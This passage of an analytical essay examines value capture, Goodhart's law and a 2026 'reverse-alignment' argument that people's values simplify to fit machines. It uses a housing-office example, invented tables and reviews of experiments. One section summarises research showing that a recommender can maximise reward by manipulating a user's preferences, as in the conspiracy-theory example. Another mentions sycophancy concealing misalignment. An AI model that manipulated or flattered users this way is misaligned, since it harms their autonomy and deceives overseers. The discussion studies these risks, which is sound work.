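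Nguyen thinks a better number would not solve the problem, because institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere. In an example he takes from the historian Theodore Porter, the English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. A soldier who received a hide knew he could live on it. But only local people could say how big a hide was, so a distant official preferred acres. An acre is the same size everywhere, and for that reason it doesn't show whether the land can support a family, which is what matters to the soldier.

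Nguyen accepts that people often choose this freely. They buy a Fitbit because they want the motivation, and it does make them walk more. He objects that the borrowed value fits them badly and that they lose the chance to adjust it, since they can't change how a Fitbit counts steps. When he took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of climbing ever harder grades, and it made him miserable. He began to enjoy himself when he switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them with control. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he thinks people generally find good values this way, by living with a goal for a while and noticing whether they are absorbed or bored.

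Nguyen accepts that the trade is sometimes worth making, because a shared target for vaccinations or carbon emissions achieves things that many personal interpretations could not. He also describes a milder problem, "value swamping", which affects people who write their own targets. In his slightly fictionalised example, humanities staff at his university agreed to campaign for 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen also wanted more creative research, but this never became a target because nobody could track creativity from year to year. A council that drew up its points scheme with residents would face the same pressure to leave out what it could not track, even if it consulted them well.

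### Law school rankings

Nguyen's main evidence comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a book by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder about US News & World Report's rankings of American law schools. According to them, schools had distinct missions before the rankings. Some specialised in academic research or corporate law, and others served poor communities nearby. Applicants had to read about the schools, visit them and talk to people, which made many think about what they wanted from a legal career.

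The ranking formula gave most weight to new students' grades and admission test scores and to graduates' employment rate. A school that admitted local students with weaker scores fell in the rankings, and then lost donations and applicants. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools gave up their original missions and reorganised around the formula. They also found from online discussions among prospective students that the rankings had come to dominate most students' choices.

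This is stronger evidence of changed behaviour than of changed values. Nguyen points out that a dean could hate the rankings and still chase a higher rank to protect the school's budget. He thinks the students are the clearer case, because most of them seemed to care about rank for its own sake. But employers care about rank too, so a student who only wanted a good job would behave much the same way. People who discuss admissions online may also be unusually interested in rankings. Nobody measured the same students' values before and after they first saw a ranking.

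Another of Nguyen's cases avoids part of this difficulty. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, and its committee warned at length that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that governments still became intensely interested in their rank, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. Prestige may have been enough to motivate them.

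Value capture may also be incomplete or reversible. In November 2022 the law schools at Yale and Harvard stopped cooperating with the US News rankings, and dozens of others followed. Yale's dean complained that the formula penalised schools for supporting careers in the public interest. After three decades of annual rankings, some people who ran these schools could still tell the ranking apart from what they cared about. Yale had come first every year, though, so it had less to lose by objecting than most schools did.

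Nguyen himself is another example. In an interview reported in Daily Nous's *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he describes going into philosophy to think about the meaning of life, then becoming obsessed with the status of the journals that published him. He wrote papers that bored him, until the boredom made him question what he was doing.

### Goodhart's law and a gap that closes

Value capture is easy to confuse with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. As applicants in the housing office learn which answers earn points, the score becomes a less and less reliable guide to who needs a flat, but the caseworkers' idea of need stays the same.

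In value capture, the caseworkers' own idea of need shifts toward the score. Suppose the office shows its caseworkers pairs of applications without the scores, asks which household is in greater need, and checks how often their answers match the score. Suppose it also shows the same pairs to retired caseworkers who left before the scheme began. The figures below are invented.

| What has happened | Score agrees with present caseworkers | Score agrees with retired caseworkers |
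|---|---|---|
| The scheme has just begun | 80% | 80% |
| Applicants have learned to raise their scores | 60% | 60% |
| Caseworkers have adopted the score as their idea of need | 95% | 80% |
| Both | 95% | 60% |

When only Goodhart's law is at work, caseworkers can see that something is wrong and complain, but with value capture they stop complaining. In the bottom row, the score appears to be a better guide to need than ever, although by the standards people had at the start it has become much worse. A company that tested an AI system by how well it agreed with the current staff would report that the system was very successful.

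Agreement with the retired caseworkers is not a perfect test either. They may have favoured applicants who were charming or persistent, and their successors could have learned from a points scheme to notice quiet families in worse conditions. A gap can therefore close because people have learned something. To tell learning from value capture, the office would have to ask whether caseworkers still question the score, and what they do when a case like that of the widower's neighbour doesn't fit it.

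### Value collapse

*Automated Influence and Value Collapse* (White, 2024) develops a further idea of Nguyen's, value collapse, which would explain why people might not recover. What people value directs their attention, and an explicit value such as a step count directs it very narrowly. As a result, they mostly don't notice the experiences that might show them what the number leaves out. For example, a man who judges his holiday by his step count won't think much about what going to the opera would have been like.

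White also criticises Nguyen's claims. He says that, taken alone, they go beyond the evidence, because we shouldn't assume that values limit attention so clearly. To fill the gap, he cites a 2011 experiment in which people learned to associate a colour with money. In a later task, the colour still slowed their search for the target, even though it was irrelevant.

The experiment supports the first step, that rewards affect attention. It falls well short of showing that a person can lose the ability to notice that her life has become too narrow, and White admits that it partly conflates value with reward and doesn't resemble life online. Nguyen's boredom is slight evidence against such a loss, since he felt it while he was still chasing journal rankings.

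White mainly argues against the popular belief that apps and advertisements seize people's attention in a way they can't resist. He cites figures collected by the writer Tim Hwang, including a 2009 study in which about 8 per cent of internet users accounted for 85 per cent of clicks on advertisements. A 2013 study of more than a million customers found that online advertisements had little or no effect on people between 20 and 40. These figures are old, but they count against the idea that companies can reshape what people want at will. White still thinks that advertising captures values in aggregate by tying ideas such as success to particular products, even without a click or a sale. That could be true, but it would be very hard to test.

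### Why a machine might gain by changing people

A Fitbit counts steps the same way even if its owner's goals change, but a system that learns from people's reactions may also learn that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this mathematically. Inverse reinforcement learning and its relatives usually assume that a person has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action *a* can change both the state of the world *s* and the state of the person, with probability

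T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where *s′* and *θ′* are the next states. The same event can therefore be worth different amounts to the same person at different times.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them, so the first one earns −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one earns 100. If doing nothing earns 0, the totals are as follows.

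| Number of steps | Total from doing nothing | Total from showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 800 |

After *n* steps the total reward from influencing Bob is 100n − 200, so influencing him yields a net gain from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which the person's preferences can change once and cannot change back. If the system can get more reward per step on average after the change than it could before, over a long enough period its best strategy is to cause the change, however much reward it loses at first.

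Without intending harm or knowing what a conspiracy theory is, the system in this example only has to learn by trial and error that a certain sequence of actions leads to high rewards. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems which maximise engagement over long periods have roughly this objective.

It is hard to say what the objective should be instead. Ten steps of conspiracy theories score 800 by Bob's standards at each step, −1,000 by the standards he started with, and 1,000 by the standards he ends with. People often understand things better afterwards, which is a reason to use Bob's final standards, but doing so rewards the system for manipulating him, even if it looks only one step ahead. The usual training of chatbots on human feedback has a similar problem, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or false confidence may already have swayed them.

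Bob's original standards would protect him here. But if he had been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would try to keep him one, and to win him back if he ever changed his mind. Following people's original standards can also push them into lives they would hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that served this ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep him from quitting.

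Planning only a step or two ahead would remove the incentive in Bob's case, but it would make the system less useful and encourage clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that all of them either permit influence people wouldn't want or make the system too cautious. Their own most careful proposal lets the system do only what every version of the person would prefer to having no system, which in Bob's case means doing nothing.

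The mathematics cannot show which changes are bad. The numbers could be identical if the example were piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories. Most people would approve of the piano lessons because of facts about music, lies and childhood that the model leaves out.

The housing office might use a chatbot that advises applicants and learns from how satisfied they are six months after moving. It could raise satisfaction by finding flats close to the people its users care about. It could also persuade the widower's neighbour that nobody expects her to keep a promise like that. If she came to believe it, she would honestly report that she was happy across town, and the chatbot would learn that this kind of persuasion works.

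The model shows that an incentive exists, but it does not measure how often real systems act on it or how easily people change. White cites two studies in which recommender systems learned to shift users' preferences, but the users were simulated and changed according to rules the researchers had written. Testing whether people change in the same way would require experiments on people.

### Applying for a job with an AI

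Such experiments can easily find a change in behaviour without a change in values. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, separate four layers of preference: immediate wants, goals that are means to something else, sense of identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. A job applicant who describes herself differently to please an employer may have changed only her means of getting the job. But the layers affect each other. People often come to value something more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before. A change in behaviour could therefore lead to a change in values, but a study has to test for that separately.

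The largest set of experiments concerns people who believe an AI is assessing them. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report 12 studies with 13,342 participants. The researchers expected people to present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive to an AI than to a human, because people think AI gives more weight to analysis.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and described how they would approach a task. On a 7-point scale, those who expected an AI assessor rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than those who expected a human assessor.

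| Who would assess the answers | Average analytical score, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.42 |
| A human | 5.60 |
| An AI | 5.85 |

People adjusted their answers for a human assessor too, but more than twice as much for an AI. The shifts were modest, but they could change who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27 per cent of participants would have qualified with an AI assessor but not with a human one.

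The effect was smaller when something was at stake. In one study, 1,789 people who wanted a place in a research pool ranked eight of their own qualities, four analytical and four intuitive. The ranks of the analytical qualities could add up to anything from 10, if they took the top four places, to 26, so a lower total meant that a person ranked them higher. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person. Goergen and colleagues also advertised a real freelance job in two versions and found a small difference in the same direction among 278 applicants, although they could not guarantee that the two groups were comparable.

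Two results suggest that people adapted to the assessor without changing what they cared about. When participants had to write down why an algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, they presented themselves much as they did to a human. When about 390 people switched assessors between two sessions at least four days apart, their answers changed with the assessor, whichever one they met first. The experiments show that people change their behaviour by saying what they believe an AI wants to hear. This is a weaker claim than the one de Bellis makes in a University of St.Gallen article, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*: "We become what we believe AI wants to see". None of the studies measured a lasting change in values.

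It could still make people harder for machines to understand. An applicant who thinks the office's AI only understands numbers may fill in the form with bedrooms and dates and leave out her promise to the widower, even though a good language model might have understood it. Goergen and colleagues didn't test applications for public services, but they suggest them as a subject for future research.

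### Teaching an AI to be fair

People also behave differently when they know a machine will learn from them. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. They analysed the choices of 213 people who each responded to 24 offers. About half knew their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session.

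Participants who were training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers, which gave them $1 to $3, than the others did, but treated fair offers the same way. People did the same in a second experiment, where only strangers would encounter the AI. Rejecting these offers cost them little. Each participant's bonus was 5 per cent of the result of one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost about 0.6 cents on average.

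The team reports five studies in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), including one of the few experiments to check whether a change in behaviour lasts after its cause is removed. Participants who had trained an AI returned to play again, knowing that their choices would no longer train anything, and still rejected unfair offers more often. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

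Habits are not values, however. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, Kool says the team did not ask participants about their motives, and that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. If so, people were acting on a value they already held. The change was also the opposite of value capture, since participants gave more weight to fairness and less to the number of dollars on the screen. People who know that a machine is learning from them may try to set a good example for it.

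### Writing with suggestions

AI systems can influence what people write without assessing or learning from them. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as a favourite food or festival, with and without AI suggestions for completing their sentences. With the suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. When they began to describe a favourite food or holiday, the AI tended to suggest pizza or Christmas.

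Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found a similar loss of variety when about 300 people wrote very short stories. Readers rated the stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from an AI, but those stories were also more alike.

Both experiments show changed behaviour. An Indian participant who accepts a sentence about Christmas still prefers Diwali. But anyone who later used such passages to learn what Indians care about, as developers do when they train models on public text, would underestimate the difference between the two countries.

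An earlier experiment comes closer to showing a change in values. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey straight afterwards. The survey came too soon to show whether the change lasted, and new arguments can change people's opinions about social media without changing their values.

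### Feeds and political attitudes

If algorithms easily changed what people care about, the effect should show up in large experiments on social media. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different content. Over three months, their political attitudes, hostility to the other party and political knowledge did not change significantly.

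In a companion study in *Nature*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed about 23,000 Facebook users around a third less content from like-minded sources. They found no measurable effect on any of eight kinds of political attitude.

These results are evidence against the idea that a feed can quickly transform people's politics, and the large samples make it unlikely that the researchers missed a big effect. But feeds might still influence people slowly. The participants had already used the algorithmic feeds for years, their friends kept using them, and three months without an algorithm may not undo its earlier effects. Critics also pointed out that Facebook had temporarily changed its usual algorithm around the election, which complicates the comparison.

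A later experiment on X gives some support to that last possibility about earlier exposure. Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that switching users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks moved some of their political opinions about current events in a conservative direction. Switching other users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Neither group changed significantly in party identification, which is deeper than opinions about current events, or in hostility to the other side.

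### What would show a lasting change

None of these experiments shows that people's values changed permanently. They had proper comparison groups, but the longest lasted three months, and most measured what people did or said instead of what they valued. The law school rankings have had decades to affect people, but there is no similar group of students who never saw them.

A council could do better by introducing its scoring system in some randomly chosen offices a few years before the others. Each year, caseworkers in every office would rank the same kind of old application files, with the scores removed, and explain their rankings. The explanations would help reveal application capture, in which people describe their values as they always have but apply them differently. After several years, the council would withdraw the score from some offices. If caseworkers there soon began to mention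 promises and neighbours again, the score had only changed how they worked. If they kept ranking households by the old points, their idea of need had probably changed too.

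## The reverse-alignment argument of 2026 and why illegibility need not be permanent

Until someone runs such a trial, we won't know how often a score changes what people care about as well as how they work. David Jacob Harrison, a philosopher at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, thinks people's values are already getting simpler. He makes the reverse-alignment argument in *The message hidden within the pattern*, which *AI and Society* published online in April 2026.

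### Two ways to close a gap

Harrison argues that people and machines influence each other, whereas most accounts treat alignment as an engineering problem in which a designer has to specify the right goals for a machine. He says that matching machines to the "complex tapestry of human values" is notoriously difficult, but that people's values can instead become easier to satisfy.

The mechanism is Nguyen's value capture, working in a loop. People adopt an institution's measurable proxy, often without noticing, which makes them easier for the next system to read. Harrison cites the researcher Kate Crawford, who wrote that emotion recognition techniques reduce messy feelings and preferences to "something quantitative, detectable, and trackable".

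Harrison concludes that people are becoming more "machine-like", a term that fits a points form better than the AI systems of 2026. A language model can discuss the duties of neighbours at length, so someone who came to think more like one might weigh more considerations than before. Harrison's argument depends only on people becoming easier for machines to read, which can happen without people becoming more like machines.

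The argument has four premises:

- Present machines miss part of what people value.
- It is often easier to simplify what people value than to improve the machines.
- Once institutions act on a measured version of a value, people tend to adopt that version as their own.
- The resulting match between people and machines may be one that nobody should want.

This list is a reconstruction. Harrison's abstract contrasts a difficult route with one that makes values easier to satisfy, but this report adds the explicit comparison of effort and the arithmetic below. The list includes no premise that machines will always miss what they miss now, and Harrison calls the full task difficult, not impossible.

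There is good evidence that machines miss part of what people value, such as differences between societies and promises that nobody recorded, though the gap is narrower than it was in 2021. Smart and colleagues add that alignment researchers rarely study the values people already have, so part of the gap may persist because few people are looking for it.

The claim about effort is plausible for most offices. Suppose the housing office has 2,000 applicants. Talking with each of them for half an hour about neighbours and promises would take 1,000 hours, more than half of one caseworker's year. Leaving those questions off the form takes no time. Applicants learn that nobody asks about neighbours and stop bringing them up. The office saves the hours while the applicants are worse off, so this can happen even if nobody plans it. Harrison describes the human side of the problem as "surreptitiously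 modified, modulated, and manipulated", which suggests that someone does this deliberately, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

The weakest premise is that people adopt the measured version of a value, since no experiment has shown people keeping a simplified value for years. Harrison says the process is "already underway". That is a fair description of what institutions measure and how people behave, but it is unproven for what people value.

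The last premise is only that the match *may* be undesirable, which is a modest claim. One of the downsides LaCroix wants institutions to weigh would be that people had stopped caring about some things.

### Ten considerations

A temporary gap in what a machine can read can do lasting damage. Suppose people in the town weigh ten considerations when judging who should get a flat, and the office's machine can read four of them: overcrowding, illness, income and years on the list. The six it can't read include promises between neighbours and who relies on whom. Each year the machine learns to read one more, and people stop considering one that it still can't read.

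| Time | People hold | Machine reads | Match | Dropped so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0 |
| After 1 year | 9 | 5 | 56% | 1 |
| After 2 years | 8 | 6 | 75% | 2 |
| After 3 years | 7 | 7 | 100% | 3 |

The match rises from 40 to 100 per cent in three years, partly because the machine now reads seven considerations instead of four. If people had kept all ten, the match would have been 70 per cent after three years and would have reached 100 after six, so on this measure the loss of three considerations looks like faster progress.

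To generalise the example, let *U* be the number of considerations that the machine can't read at the start, *a* the number it learns each year, and *b* the number people drop each year. The gap shrinks by *a* + *b* a year, so it closes after *U*/(*a* + *b*) years. People drop *b* considerations in each of those years, so their total loss is

Ub/(a + b)

With *U* = 6, different rates give these results.

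| Machine learns each year (*a*) | People drop each year (*b*) | Years until the gap closes | Considerations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Temporary illegibility is therefore enough to cause a loss. When the machine learns one consideration a year and people drop one a year, it could have learned all three lost considerations if people had kept them for another three years. Faster learning also reduces the loss. If the machine learns five a year and people still drop one, the gap closes in a year and people lose only one.

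But faster learning helps only if people don't also drop considerations faster. More offices may rely on a better system, and people may then adapt to it more quickly. In the fourth row, both rates have risen to 5, and people lose three considerations in about seven months instead of three years.

The example treats every consideration as equally important, although losing the idea that promises matter could be worse than losing three minor customs. It also assumes that people drop only what the machine can't read. The assumption of steady rates matters less. If at any moment the machine has some chance of learning each unread consideration, and people have some chance of dropping it, the formula still gives the average loss as long as those chances stay in the ratio *a* to *b*.

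Differences in how hard the considerations are to read matter more. Suppose four of the six are fairly easy, so that the machine is five times as likely to learn each one as people are to drop it first. The odds are reversed for the other two, which depend on local custom or on the history between particular people. People then lose an average of 4 × 1/6 + 2 × 5/6, or about 2.3 considerations. The two hard ones make up a third of what the machine originally missed but about 70 per cent of the average loss.

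### If some values stayed illegible for ever

Suppose no machine will ever read two of the six considerations, while both rates remain at 1. If people drop those two early, the gap still closes after three years and people still lose three considerations. If they drop those two last, the gap lasts four years and they lose four. As long as anyone cares about something the machine can't read, the office has a reason to wish they didn't, and improving the machine won't remove that reason.

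Permanent illegibility would therefore prolong the problem and perhaps worsen it, but Harrison's argument doesn't depend on it. The argument would be weaker if it did, because none of the older arguments about rules, tacit knowledge or shapeless concepts showed that a learning machine must always miss some human values. Someone who expects machines to read all human values by 2035 can still worry that people will stop caring about some of them before then.

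A present gap doesn't guarantee a loss either, since people lose nothing if *b* is zero.

### Predictable people

People and machines can also come to match more closely while everyone's values stay the same. In a variant of the argument from January 2026, alignment may appear to succeed because algorithms have made people more predictable. Developers often treat predictability as a sign that a system is safe. But an institution that controls access to something people need can also make them predictable, by penalizing unusual choices.

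Suppose the office offers flats across town to 100 applicants, and 20 refuse because somebody nearby depends on them. A program that always predicts acceptance is right 80 per cent of the time. The office then announces that anyone who refuses an offer will lose two years of waiting time, and only two people refuse. The same program is now right 98 per cent of the time, even though it hasn't learned anything and the 18 people who gave in may care about their neighbours as much as ever.

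One way to write this is

Hₜ₊₁ = f(Mₜ, Hₜ)

where *H* stands for human values as a developer would infer them, *M* for the machine, and *t* for the time. Next year's values depend on this year's machine as well as this year's values. Most alignment methods treat *H* as a fixed target, so they would count the rise from 80 to 98 per cent as an improvement.

This variant needs less evidence than Harrison's argument, because nobody doubts that penalties change behaviour. It also supports a weaker conclusion, because refusals would probably rise again if the office dropped the penalty, whereas a change in values might outlast the scheme. Giving in to the penalty could still lead to a change in values, since people may later persuade themselves that it was for the best.

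The penalty also removes most of the office's best evidence that its files left something out, because it now has only two refusals to learn from instead of 20. In the earlier example, if this halved the machine's learning rate from 1 to 0.5 while people still dropped one consideration a year, they would lose four considerations instead of three.

The people who rate chatbots' answers could change in a similar way, gradually coming to prefer whatever chatbots usually write. A company could check for this by having raters compare the same pairs of answers every year.

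### Values in the archive

One objection is that the values people drop survive in writing. People have written about promises, loyalty and neighbours for centuries, and language models have been trained on a great deal of it. After three years, a model in the example town might recognise all ten considerations even though people there held only seven.

This is an advantage over Scott's foresters, whose tables did not record how villagers used leaves and bark. A model trained on old case notes could reveal that caseworkers used to ask who relied on an applicant and stopped years ago.

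Whether a model does this depends on what its owner trains it to do. If the company tests the model against the judgements of its present staff, the model will be marked down for mentioning the three considerations they have dropped. *The Specification Trap* points out that between one retraining and the next, a system trained on human feedback has no connection to the values behind that feedback. Retraining restores the connection, but only to the values people hold at the time, so after value capture, regular updates would teach the model the simplified values.

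Training models to follow the archive instead is also dangerous. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems which hold people closely to their past preferences could tie them to values that are becoming obsolete, and so slow changes in society's values. An archive of housing decisions from the 1950s would contain respect for promises, but also contempt for unmarried mothers. Somebody would have to decide which of these attitudes the town should recover.

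Many of the most local values never reach an archive. A model can learn from old novels that people once kept promises to elderly neighbours, but not what a particular neighbour promised a particular widower. If nobody in the town cares about such promises any more, the model can still describe them, but there is nobody it can help to keep them. An archive therefore makes the loss of a value easier to notice and perhaps to reverse, but does not prevent it.

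### Machines that can read a letter

Another objection is that Harrison's argument describes an older kind of machine. A points form can use only facts that somebody has turned into a number or a tick, but a language model can read an applicant's letter, including the paragraph about the widower. If institutions simplified people only because their machines needed simple data, better machines should remove the reason for doing so.

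This is the best objection to the argument as a forecast. In the example, it means that *a* is about to become very large. It also weakens the claim that simplifying people is easier than improving machines, because a model could hold those 2,000 half-hour conversations without using 1,000 hours of caseworkers' time.

However, people also use numbers because they are easy to compare and defend, not only because machines need them, so the office may still ask the language model to read the letter and return a score from 0 to 100. The model would process the promise in the letter, but anyone reading its output would see only "71". Caseworkers could come to think of need as whatever that score measures, just as they might with a points form.

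The office could instead ask for a paragraph of reasons with each score, which would keep the promise visible. Whether institutions do this depends partly on cost and partly on habit, and auditors would probably keep preferring numbers for a while.

People also adapt to what they believe about a machine, and those beliefs may be out of date. The machine's ability to read seven considerations doesn't help an applicant who believes it reads only four and so leaves out the other three. The office could reduce this problem with fairly little effort by telling applicants what the system takes into account and asking them to write about anything else that matters.

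### Changes people are glad of

Some values are no loss when people stop holding them. Suppose one of the three dropped considerations was that flats should go to families with the right surname, and another was a fondness for charming applicants. Most people would be glad the town had dropped them.

*Position* (2026), whose subtitle calls for aligning AI to "our aspirations, not our flaws", argues that human preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, even when they are coherent and legitimate in their own community. It therefore rejects aligning AI to whatever people prefer, including through pluralistic alignment, and proposes a minimum standard based on what people would want from AI on reflection. Under this standard, for example, an AI system should be accurate rather than flattering.

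The paper is right that the values people had before a machine arrived have no special authority. Harrison's argument would fail if it treated every simplification as damage. But people's aspirations can't settle which changes to welcome, because value capture can change aspirations too. For example, a caseworker who has used the score for ten years may sincerely aspire to apply it more consistently.

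Asking people whether they approve of a change is therefore useful but not conclusive. Kanwal and Tran note that if alignment only means satisfying the preferences people express, we can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. Approval should count for more when people know how the change came about, have heard the best case for their old view, and could return to it without penalty.

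It would also help to look at *which* values people had dropped. If they gave up values because they had found good arguments against them, there would be no obvious reason for the dropped values to be mostly ones that machines couldn't read. In the example, all three came from the six that were unread at the start. That looks suspicious, but if people had dropped any three of the ten at random, it would still happen with probability

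(6/10) × (5/9) × (4/8) = 1/6

The pattern would be weak evidence with ten considerations. Suppose instead that there were a hundred, that 60 were unread, and that people had dropped 30, all from the unread ones. The probability of this happening by chance would be below one in a hundred million. Even then, there could be an innocent explanation. For instance, favouritism is hard for a machine to read because officials hide it, and a town might drop it for good reasons.

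### Values that come back

People sometimes recover a value, as Nguyen seems to have done once journal rankings began to bore him. If caseworkers started asking about neighbours again as soon as the office withdrew its score, the process Harrison describes would be easier to reverse than his argument implies.

A temporary loss can still do harm. If the machine in the example went on learning one consideration a year, now from old records, it would learn the three lost ones after four, five and six years. Even if people revived each one as soon as the machine learned it, each would have been missing for three years. A family that the office had moved across town in that time would not get its old street back just because caseworkers had rediscovered the importance of neighbours.

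Recovery also depends on somebody noticing what is missing, which is easiest while people who remember the old practice can still say what it was for. If everyone in a town has moved at least once under the points scheme, there may be few people left who know what it was like to rely on a neighbour for twenty years. Residents could read about it, and some might decide to try it, but they would have to rebuild the practice from the beginning.

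There is little evidence on how quickly people recover. The experiments on teaching an AI to be fair and on X's feed both found behaviour that outlasted its cause, but neither followed people for years or tested whether a simplified value had become richer again.

### Reading people too well

Making *a* in the formula as large as possible would let machines read everything before people can drop it, but full legibility has its own dangers. The states Scott describes wanted legible populations that they could tax and conscript, and some people had good reason to stay out of reach. A system that could model exactly why the neighbour refused to move could also be used to find the argument most likely to make her give in.

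It might also have a reason to use that argument, since a system can sometimes score higher by changing what people want, as it could with Bob and the conspiracy theories. The ten-consideration example doesn't allow for this because it assumes a value is safe once the machine has learned it.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* also mentions sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sycophancy can help conceal a system's misalignment, and a system that has learned a lot about someone can flatter them more convincingly.

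This counts against treating more legibility as a complete remedy, though it doesn't refute the claim that a gap in legibility can lead to a loss. In the formula, the loss is zero whenever *b* is zero, however slowly the machine learns, so another remedy is for an office to try to stop people from dropping what its system can't read. It could tell staff and applicants that the score covers four considerations out of ten, and let caseworkers allocate some flats without the score. It could also ask staff to explain regularly where the score went wrong, which would keep them thinking about the other six considerations.

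These measures have drawbacks. Caseworkers who decide without a score can be biased, and every exception gives another applicant grounds for appeal. But the measures don't require anyone to hand over private messages, and they would work with the machines offices already have.

### What would count against the argument

Harrison's argument could become impossible to test, because its supporters can point to the gap if the match between people and machines stays low, and say that people have been simplifying themselves if it rises. To avoid this, they would have to compare the machine with a record of what people valued before it arrived, as well as with what people value now.

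This matters because companies already market "value-aligned" products to governments around the world, according to Smart and colleagues, who also report that the European Parliament chose an Anthropic system based on the company's claim that its method produces value-aligned AI. A buyer told that a system agrees with its users 95 per cent of the time should ask whether it agreed with them before they started using it, and what has changed since.

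*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, defines alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous systems. Under that definition, a single measurement at the end could never be enough, because it would leave out how each side had changed.

Several findings would count strongly against the argument:

- *Machines no longer miss much.* If systems with complete case files overlooked very little that experienced caseworkers and the applicants themselves thought important, *U* would be close to zero. The test would have to cover things that never reach the file.
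- *Institutions stop simplifying.* If offices that adopted language models began to accept longer and more varied accounts from applicants, and acted on them, that would suggest that reading people had become easier than simplifying them.
- *People don't adopt the measured version.* If caseworkers in randomly chosen offices used a score for years and still judged old files just as their colleagues elsewhere did, *b* would be close to zero.
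- *The changes are ones people have reason to want.* The dropped values might turn out to be no harder to read than the ones people kept, and people might still approve of dropping them after hearing the case for the other side.

The argument could also be correct but unimportant. If machines learned fifty considerations for every one that people dropped, people would lose about 2 per cent of what the machines had originally missed. AI is improving quickly, so this is possible. But *a* depends on more than how often companies release better models. A housing office that buys the best available model but gives it the same old form will learn nothing new about promises.

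A forecast that machines will eventually read every human value would not refute the argument, because people may no longer hold all of those values by then.
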